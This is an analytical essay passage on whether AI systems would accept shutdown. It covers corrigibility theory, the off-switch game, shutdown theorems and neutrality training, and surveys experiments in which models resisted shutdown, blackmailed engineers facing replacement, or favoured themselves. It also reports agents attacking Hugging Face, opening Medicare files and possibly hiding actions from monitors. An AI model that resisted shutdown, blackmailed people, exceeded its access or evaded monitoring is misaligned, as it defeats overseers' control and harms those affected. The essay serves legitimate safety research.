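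If two states each launched a system with an independent 15% risk of catastrophe, the figure the paper uses, the total risk would be about 28%. A state that held back would therefore nearly halve the danger to itself, even if its rival went ahead. This is encouraging, but it would restrain governments only if they believed the risk was that high. The paper cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster. A government that chose to listen to the remaining researchers could easily conclude that it was safe to race.

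Coordination is the usual answer to the problem of several developers, and the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* argued for it in July 2026. If all six developers in the example cut their yearly chance of starting a superintelligence from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one does so falls from 26% to about 6%, a far larger drop than any of them could achieve alone. Coordination also lets each developer slow down without fear of giving the others the lead, provided it can check that they have slowed down too.

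Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Some parties might cheat and continue in secret. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. These risks are reasons to design an agreement carefully, with inspections and clear conditions for ending the pause. They are weaker reasons to reject any agreement, since an unrestricted race also has secret and military programmes.

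O'Sullivan argues that calling superintelligence inevitable hides a choice. Many people do call it inevitable, and conclude that none of this matters. Executives who say it is coming whatever anyone does are usually helping to build it. The example of the six developers supports O'Sullivan's argument, because the figure of 95% over ten years assumes that six boards of directors and their governments will keep making the same decisions for a decade.

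Unusually few people also have to agree at present, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, a dangerous model might eventually run on ordinary consumer hardware. Anyone with a computer could then choose when to switch it on.

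## Whether an AI has reason to let itself be switched off

A capable enough AI might try to stop people from switching it off. The usual argument for expecting this resistance doesn't assume that the AI has a survival instinct, so it doesn't conflict with the common reply that machines have no fear of death. That reply may be right, since animals got their survival instinct from evolution and an AI would have one only if somebody put it there.

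### Why staying on helps with almost any goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the argument with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes his remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that understood this would have a reason to disable its off switch before setting out, because someone might switch it off on the way. Russell says the same of a machine trying to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi.

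The general claim is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would want some of the same means, such as staying in operation. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the case for it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Applied to the off switch, it runs as follows:

1. An agent with a goal does whatever it expects to serve that goal best.
2. For most goals, the agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running.
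3. So most agents have a reason to keep running, whatever their goals are.
4. An agent stops running if someone uses its off switch.
5. So most agents have a reason to keep people from using it.

Suppose someone switches off the coffee robot on one trip in twenty, and the robot always succeeds otherwise. If it leaves the switch alone, it has a 95% chance of fetching the coffee. Disabling the switch would take two seconds, have no other drawback, and raise that chance to 100%. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch even if it doesn't value its own existence.

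The argument shows only that such an agent has *a* reason to resist. The reason disappears if the robot's goal is to fetch the coffee unless someone tells it to stop, and it may be weak if another robot would fetch the coffee instead. Russell hedged his claim, writing that machines would act this way given "more or less any definite objective".

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown by its operators. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists that paper's further conditions: a corrigible system also doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair its safety measures if they break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. A robot that obeys its off switch but doesn't tell anyone when the switch's wire comes loose would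 therefore not be corrigible.

### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues looked for a motive that would make a robot want to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants whatever is best for its owner but isn't sure what that is. It is considering some act, and it has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving her the chance to stop it.
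- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do, and let her either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes the act has a 0.9 probability of being worth +10 to her and a 0.1 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If she always judges correctly, she will allow the act when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. Deferring to her is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the robot does better by deferring.

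Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring to an owner who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out good or bad, even if the robot is nearly certain the act is good.

But people make mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability *e*, she will block some good acts and allow some bad ones. Deferring is then worth:

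0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

This exceeds 7 only while *e* is below about 0.18. A robot that expected its owner to be wrong one time in five would act without asking her. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes surer of itself:

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring if the owner is never wrong | Owner's error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
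|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An owner who is wrong 5% of the time can therefore switch off a robot that is 90% sure, but not one that is 99% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, since the car knows better than the toddler what it is supposed to do. A superintelligence might consider all humans similarly unqualified to switch it off.

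If the robot's estimates are accurate, its owner is better off on average when it ignores her. But it may be confident and wrong, and people who can't follow its reasoning will have trouble telling when it is wrong. A capable system would also tend to become more confident over time. In the game, the robot can learn about its owner's wishes only from whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, use those sources to learn what she wants, and then decide for itself. A superintelligence could study almost everything people have written about what they want.

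Designers could try to keep the robot unsure, but a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants is less useful to its owner, and the loss grows with the number of acts it has to choose among. If it is extremely uncertain, it can't tell which acts are worth proposing.

### Whether uncertainty guarantees deference

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) thinks that the game does not guarantee that an AI will let itself be switched off. He uses Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. Because the gain from asking is so small, Rob will book without asking if it thinks there is more than about a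 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading.

Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a version of the game in which the person has no incentive to lie to the robot. That would deal with deliberate lies, but not with mishearing or self-deception. Designers also couldn't easily make Rob ignore the possibility of misleading answers, because an AI that naive about people would be bad at many jobs that involve them.

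Rob might also listen to Alice without deferring to her. If it puts the chance of a misleading answer at 2%, it will book the hotel whatever she says, so it loses nothing by listening.

Neth adds that some agents wouldn't want to know the human's answer. An agent that cares most about the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. An agent may also have reason to avoid new evidence if it doubts that it will draw the right conclusion from it, and no physical machine can be certain that its reasoning will never go wrong.

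The off-switch game appealed to designers because they wouldn't have to describe people's preferences correctly in advance. The robot would defer whenever it was wrong about them. His most damaging criticism is that once people can give misleading answers, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about what they want. Those beliefs are presumably just as hard to get right.

Neth refutes only the guarantee that a robot unsure what people want will defer to them. Such a robot will still defer more often than one that is certain of its goal. But an AI's reason to defer is weakest when it is confident and people think it is wrong, which is when they most need an off switch.

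### Two theorems about shutdown

The robot in the off-switch game at least wants what is best for its owner. Two mathematical results drop this assumption.

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents satisfying some conditions that seem harmless will often fail to meet these requirements.

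Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the off button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can act to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. It values the future at 100 if it stays on and 20 if it is switched off. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 60, lowering the chance of a press has 92, and raising it has 28, so the agent lowers it. If the agent values being off at 100 and staying on at 20, it tries to get someone to press the button instead.

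Most of Thornley's assumptions require the agent to be consistent. Its preferences don't form cycles or depend on which other options are available, it prefers a higher chance of a better result, and it plans by predicting what it will do later. He also assumes that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

An agent would have no reason to interfere with its off switch if it valued staying on and being off exactly equally, but this is hard to arrange in a useful agent. Suppose an agent that earns money for its owner is equally content to stop now or to run for another year and earn £1,000. It prefers earning £1,001 to earning £1,000, so it must also prefer running for another year and earning £1,001 to stopping now. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off if it could earn even £1 more.

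In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider what a trained agent would do in a situation unlike any it met in training. Many goals can produce the same behaviour during training. They represent a goal as a reward function, which gives every situation a value, and assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training.

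Suppose the agent can either shut down or move to a situation that it can return to repeatedly. If its reward function assigns 10 to shutdown, collected once, and 1 to each visit to the other situation, for a total of 5 after discounting later visits, the agent will shut down. If the two values are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and the repeated visits are worth 50, so the agent will avoid shutdown. Neither situation occurred in training, so both reward functions fit the training equally well. Every reward function that leads the agent to shut down therefore has at least one counterpart that leads it to avoid shutdown. If the agent could keep returning to any of nine situations, each such function has nine counterparts, and the chance that the agent will shut down is at most one in ten.

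The result also assumes that the agent gives enough weight to later rewards and that it can't return from the new situation to any it encountered in training.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, who also disputes the intelligence explosion, argues that the assumptions poorly describe the AI that people are likely to build, though he doesn't challenge the mathematics. He therefore considers the results weak evidence that an AI about to cause a catastrophe would resist shutdown.

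Against Krakovna and Kramar, he argues that training does constrain behaviour in new situations. He imagines someone deciding whether to steal an unattended albino snake. That person has never faced this choice before, but has learned enough about theft and snakes to walk away. Current models likewise learn general features of situations rather than a separate response to each one, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

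This is a strong objection to the assumption that every reward function is equally likely, and without that assumption the one-in-ten figure is unsupported. But Thorstad accepts that what an AI learns in training doesn't always carry over correctly. A system may also behave well in training only because it has no real chance to resist. Thorstad welcomes the suggestion that developers include plenty of shutdown requests in training, which would help most if the system couldn't tell them from real ones.

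He answers Thornley with the example of his own dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but once he has asked, it would rather drop it. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has made a request. When someone asks it to stop, the agent learns that they think carrying on would be bad, perhaps disastrous. An agent that respects people's wishes will also see a difference between tampering with a button that nobody has mentioned and tampering with the button after being asked to shut down.

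The off-switch game shows how much the information in a shutdown request could matter. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that an act is worth +10 but sees a 1% chance that it is worth −500. If a person is wrong with probability e, acting is worth 4.9 and deferring to them is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, so the robot will defer to a person who is wrong up to about a third of the time. If the bad outcome were worth −20 instead, the robot would stop deferring once the person was wrong about 2% of the time. A well-meaning AI that took the possibility of catastrophe seriously would therefore have good reason to obey fairly unreliable people.

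A request to stop gives an AI a reason to do so only if it expects people to know something it doesn't. A superintelligence that had already considered and rejected their objection would learn little from hearing it. If the AI didn't care what was good for people, it would mainly learn from an urgent request that they were about to use the switch.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an AI may have many goals, including respect for people, that could outweigh its reasons for staying on. A catastrophe would also hinder many goals, so an AI might have its own reasons to avoid one. An AI that wanted to cure people's diseases could hardly do so if no people were left, although one that wanted to calculate pi could carry on. Thorstad says that his dog doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. But people have bred dogs for thousands of years and could get rid of aggressive ones.

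These objections still allow the narrower claim that an AI has reason to resist shutdown if it pursues a goal over a long period, gives little weight to what people want, and can affect whether they switch it off. Instrumental convergence and the two theorems don't show how likely anyone is to build such a system. Some language models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, so such resistance is not purely theoretical.

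Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict a catastrophe, which is reasonable when they use these arguments to show that one is likely. But the claim that superintelligence is safe because it has an off switch also needs support, and gaps in the argument that an AI would resist being switched off are not evidence that it would cooperate.

### Making an AI indifferent to shutdown

Soares and colleagues studied a method called utility indifference, which aims to remove an AI's reason to resist being switched off by changing what it values. Utility is a number that represents how good an agent considers an outcome. The method adds a correction to the utility of being switched off so that it always equals the expected utility of staying on. If the agent expects 100 from staying on and 20 from being off, the correction is 80. If its prospects from staying on then improve to 150, the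 correction rises to 130, so the two options remain equal.

Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, defends the same idea and thinks it makes the problem fairly tractable. But an agent that is exactly indifferent has no reason to protect its off switch either. It will disable the switch if that saves it a little effort, and it has no reason to tell anyone if the switch breaks. The unsure robot in the off-switch game does have a reason to protect the switch, because it expects to benefit from a working one.

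Designers would also have to define "off". Tyler points out that a machine might have built other machines or hired contractors, who would continue its work after it stopped. A machine instructed never to act again might destroy itself to make sure it didn't. He suggests having the AI go quiet before shutdown and call off its helpers, and treating any machines it has built as parts of itself that must stop too. These measures require designers to describe in advance everything the AI might set in motion, which would be hard if the AI were cleverer than they are.

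The method also requires developers to write the AI's utility function, or at least to add a precise correction to it. They can't do this with current models, because a model's goals, so far as it has any, come from training. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that many proposals for getting AI to accept shutdown are difficult to implement with machine learning or to test on today's systems.

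### No preference about how long to run

Thornley proposed an approach that developers can try out through training, and tested it with Cullen and other colleagues. They trained an agent to have no preference between runs of different lengths, but to prefer better results to worse ones among runs of the same length.

This resembles indifference, but it avoids the problem with the extra pound in another way. A person may have no preference between a week in Rome and a week in the mountains, and still have none if the hotel in Rome becomes £10 cheaper, because she isn't rating the two holidays as equal on a single scale. An agent with the same attitude to short and long runs wouldn't start to prefer the long one because it became slightly more profitable.

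Suppose an agent will earn £10 if someone shuts it down early and £30 if they let it run longer, and each is equally likely. It could pay £2 to interfere with the off switch, which would raise the chance of the longer run to 90%. Its average earnings, net of the £2, would rise from £20 to £26, so an ordinary profit-seeking agent would pay. The agent Thornley describes compares only runs of the same length. Interfering would leave it with £8 instead of £10 in a short run and £28 instead of £30 in a long one, so it leaves the switch alone.

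To train this attitude, Cullen and colleagues put an agent in the same situation many times and gave it less reward for choosing a length it had already chosen often. The reward for collecting a coin is:

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, *a* is how often it has chosen that length before, *i* is the number of the current run, and *k* is the number of lengths available. The constant λ was 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths, and in its first ten runs the agent chose the long one eight times. The formula multiplies its next reward by 0.9³, or about 0.73, if it chooses the long one again, and by about 1.37 if it chooses the short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. It does best by choosing between the two lengths at random with equal probability, and then collecting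 as much as possible.

Cullen and colleagues trained the agents to collect coins on grids of up to five squares by five, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They used 976 grids for training and 200 with different layouts for testing. They scored the agents on neutrality, which is highest when an agent chooses evenly between run lengths, and on usefulness, the share of the available coins an agent collected in a run of the length it chose. With two run lengths, the maximum for both measures is 1, and agents trained with either of two standard learning methods scored about 0.75 on each. They were also 11% or 18% more useful, depending on the method, than agents trained in the ordinary way, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from learning the training grids too closely.

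In a post on a revised version of the work, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, the same researchers report that this training roughly halved the average probability that two small language models would give something up to influence when they were shut down. The training also made one of the models tend to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so was worthwhile by Thornley's criteria.

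Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness does not reflect a loss of performance. On one grid, the best an agent can do is collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets 4. A perfectly neutral agent chooses it half the time and averages 3, but still gets the maximum usefulness score. If the long-run coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51, and its shortfall against the ordinary agent grows without limit as that coin's value rises.

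Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They couldn't reward agents for the total value of the coins, because the agents would then learn to press the button that delays shutdown. Some loss of usefulness is therefore unavoidable when the extra value comes from delaying shutdown, but the loss is harder to justify when nobody wants the agent to stop. If a cleaner was about to unplug it by mistake in the middle of an important job, a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to prevent it. Whether neutrality is worth this loss depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks nobody has established that.

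The training also doesn't guarantee that people could switch off other agents the AI creates. A neutral agent would create them if they improved its results in runs of every length. The researchers reply that exact copies would be neutral too, and that operators would probably notice what a neutral agent was doing because it wouldn't spend resources to hide it. This is reassuring if the operators understand what they see.

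### An AI that wants to be switched off

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest giving an AI the goal of being shut down, the opposite of Russell's coffee robot. People control the off switch and promise to use it once the AI has done some useful work. The AI has to do the work as long as it is too weak to reach the switch itself. If it becomes dangerously capable, it can reach the switch and turns itself off.

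Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. He suggests keeping the AI inside two barriers, one within the other, with a simple off switch just beyond the inner one. The inner barrier is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability could get through it and reach the switch. For example, the developers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. If the AI ever got unrestricted internet access, or learned to manipulate people into visiting websites for it, it could immediately have itself shut down, as it wanted.

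A dangerous AI that wanted to be shut down would then have a reason to reveal itself, whereas almost any other goal would give it a reason to hide. Developers could also combine the goal of being shut down with other safety measures. The drawback is that such an agent will shut down immediately if it can, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes of an earlier example. As a system became more capable, it would also get better at shutting itself down instead of doing its work.

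Conitzer also lists more dangerous failures. The AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world. It might first create other powerful systems to make sure it stayed off. If it couldn't yet reach the switch, it might rearrange the world to make its eventual shutdown more certain. An AI that depended on people to press the switch might threaten or harm them until they did. Developers could tell it to shut down quickly and with little effect on anything else, but they would have to define "quickly" and "little effect" for a system looking for the surest way to stop.

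If people had come to depend on such an AI and it reached the switch, they could also end up in the position of the people in Stock's story.

Conitzer also doubts that people would respect the safety valve. If a valuable system shut itself down, its owners could study how it had got through the inner barrier and decide whether it was safe to continue. They could also just strengthen the barrier and switch the AI back on. If they did this every time, they would eventually have a very capable AI that could not get through the barrier to the switch, and it might find some other way to get itself shut down.

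## Tests of whether present models accept shutdown

Nobody has deployed an AI designed to want shutdown, so operators depend on whether ordinary models accept it. Early tests asked models whether they would. In 2023 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models with more training from human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). Such answers are weak evidence of how a model will behave. A model may write that it wants to keep running because characters in stories do, and further training can teach it to deny this without changing how it acts. Later experiments gave models a task and an order to stop, and recorded what they did.

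### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published the best-known of these experiments in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

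The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers also told Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. It resisted in 2% of runs when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

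Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, describes a similar experiment from 2025. They ran each version 1,000 times on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown message might appear, and it must comply | 84% |
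| Complying mattered more than the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after the shutdown wiped it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown came only after it had finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. The 7% figure isn't comparable with Palisade's results, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any delay as a failure, even if the model then complied. A model that complied in all 1,000 runs could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns.

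### Self-preservation or conflicting orders

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were unsure which of two orders took priority. A survival instinct should have been strongest when the model expected to be wiped, but they found no sign of one. When Gemini failed to comply despite a warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. They don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but think this experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

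Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance to the unfinished task, but the two groups differ over how reliably a clear instruction prevents that resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found Palisade's instructions less effective than their own, but they didn't test Grok 4, the model that Palisade found hardest to stop.

In the comments on the post, one reader objects that finishing a task is the motive that instrumental convergence predicts, and that Russell's coffee robot has no survival instinct either. On this view, the clearer instructions worked only because present models give more weight to instructions than to the usefulness of staying on, and developers can't write an instruction against every bad act that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that the experiment is evidence only that models avoid shutdown to finish a particular task, which is different from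 a general tendency to stay on.

The researcher's distinction is sound but less reassuring than it may seem. The experiment suggests that a model may treat an order to stop as an obstacle unless someone has already told it which order takes priority, though the result is poor evidence that models value their own survival. An operator who anticipates the conflict can prevent it with a one-sentence instruction, but an operator who gives an agent a long job may never think to include one.

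### Models facing replacement

Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models in fictional companies that year. In the main scenario, a model with access to company emails learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most models were willing to let an executive die.

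The researchers deliberately limited the models' options so that they had to choose between failing and doing harm. They noted that real workplaces usually offer other choices, such as raising the problem with someone, and called the scenario with the executive "extremely contrived". The figures therefore show how these models behave under such constraints and do not estimate how often they would do harm at work.

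In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the existing system and once as its proposed successor, with the same performance figures. Thirteen models favoured themselves in both roles more than 40% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so in 61% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. The bias was strongest when the upgrade offered little improvement, and models that reasoned for longer generally showed less of it.

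This tests what models advise, not whether they accept shutdown, and the models may have been playing the roles they were given, as a salesman does when he recommends his own product. The result would still matter if a company asked its AI system whether to replace that system.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models have replaced all those that Palisade, DeepMind and Lynch's team tested. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models, several released that year, on seven routine computing jobs. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. In two jobs, the shortcut meant interfering with a shutdown.

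Across all seven jobs, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none in 168 runs each. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%, but telling the models that success was critical made no difference. This fits the view that models resist when it helps with the task, although the rates also cover other kinds of shortcut.

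In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of shutdown itself. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of programming work and asked a model to respond as if it had been doing the work. They ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of seven models, 150 recordings, six versions of the request and ten interruption points. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their authorised operator.

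Models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% on any set. The highest rates came from a set of command-line tasks, on which the researchers also tried requests without signatures and fake requests hidden in files and data that the models were reading:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
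|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that shuts down for anyone is easy to sabotage, so a low rate of resistance isn't always good. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed real shutdown requests but also obeyed most fake ones. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests, but it also ignored almost a quarter of the real ones when they had no signature. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable doubt about who is asking, which developers can reduce by giving models a way to check.

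Doubt about whether a request is genuine doesn't explain all of the failures. In recordings of real developers' work, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models often gave unfinished work as their reason. In one case, Kimi K3 was ordered to stop and told that its computing budget was nearly spent, but it decided to finish the job quickly.

The test has important limits. Biyani and colleagues blocked any commands the models issued. They measured only whether a model obeyed a request, not whether it would try to keep people from making one. The models got their goals from their instructions, so the results don't show how a model would behave if it had learned a harmful goal in training.

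### Better behaviour or recognising a test

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on its blackmail test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company achieved this. The safety training of the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with little tool use. When those models had to act on their own, they apparently fell back on what they had learned about AI behavior from internet text and science fiction.

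Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations similar to those in three tests. The model's average rate of misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked at least as well and took far less text, even though those examples were very different from the tests.

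A perfect score on the blackmail test can be misleading. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on imitations of the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. Later Claude models were not trained on those imitations, but their training data may include some of the many reports about the test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new problems and found other kinds of serious misconduct in simulations with recent models from several companies.

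Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given no warning and failed to comply, a third of the runs included reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. With a warning, there were fewer failures, but 89% of them included such reasoning. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from models treating the test as a game to be won.

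Biyani and colleagues provide the best evidence that the improvement is real. They asked two other AI models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average was 0.79 for the recordings of real developers' work, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. The tests therefore weren't obviously artificial, though the models under test might have noticed clues that the judges missed. On those recordings, four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, always complied. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, to which these results may not apply.

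### What the tests imply about a catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some present models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future models probably will too unless developers prevent it. He denies that this shows they would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe, and gives four reasons to doubt that Palisade's experiment supports that conclusion.

First, the models were solving maths problems and weren't about to harm anyone. Thorstad expects a model to give more weight to an urgent, well-justified request. That is plausible, but urgency can also arouse suspicion. In the tests on developers' recordings, Kimi K3 failed to comply with 7.4% of requests that cited an emergency in a live system, compared with 1.8% of all requests. Across all three sets of tasks, models that ignored such requests usually questioned whether the requests were genuine.

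Second, Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. Several studies have now used different tasks, which weakens this objection somewhat. But the more realistic studies found that resistance was uncommon, which supports his view that it isn't widespread.

Third, he says that the problem was largely limited to Grok 4, one of thirteen models. This is true of the runs in which the researchers told models to allow shutdown, but without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. A low average is also not very reassuring if one widely used model resists. Anyone can download and run Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the highest rate of resistance in the largest test.

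Finally, he points out that clearer instructions removed the effect in the three models that DeepMind tested. Developers could and should include such instructions in every agent they build. But this works only while a model gives its instructions priority, and a model pursuing a goal of its own might not.

These replies do not refute Thorstad's conclusion, because none of the experiments involved a system that could cause a catastrophe. The good results have the same limitation, since the researchers could have stopped the computer whatever the model did.

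## What it takes to switch off a running system

Researchers can stop a model in a laboratory with one command, because they are already watching it, know where it is running and can do without it. A system in wide use may be hard to stop even if it never resists. People have to notice that something is wrong, judge how serious it is, agree to act, reach every running copy and cope without the system. If each of these five steps independently had a 90% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 59% of the time.

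A system's owners often want the qualities that make it hard to switch off. They want it to work fast, keep running when a machine breaks down, spread to new customers, and be so useful that people build their businesses around it. Such a system would be hard to stop even if it had no preference about whether it ran.

### Noticing in time

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people may realize too late that they should turn off a machine that works faster than they do. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but can't stand up because he can't feel what position he is in. People with a working off switch could be just as helpless if they didn't know what the machine was doing. The machine doesn't have to be cleverer than its owner for this to happen. Wiener also imagined a bottle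 factory that runs at full speed and bankrupts its owner, who finds out too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that he had often heard people say learning machines posed no new danger because anyone could turn them off. He replied that people would first need "information as to whether the danger point has come", and that building a machine doesn't guarantee having this information. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, a draughts program of the time could already beat the man who had programmed it.

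The incidents of 2026 support Wiener. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it then moved to contain them. An OpenAI agent had also opened files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, on 18 June, and the company learned of this only in August. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents much sooner if it had known what they were doing.

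OpenAI discovered the July attack nine days after it began. In that time, a system working at 50 times human speed would do 450 days of human work. At least 44 days passed in the Medicare case, enough for about six years of human work at the same speed.

OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It presumably missed at least some of these incidents when they happened. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

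Outsiders are less able than the company to detect a loss of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, people can change it and run it where nobody is monitoring it.

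### Judging an alarm

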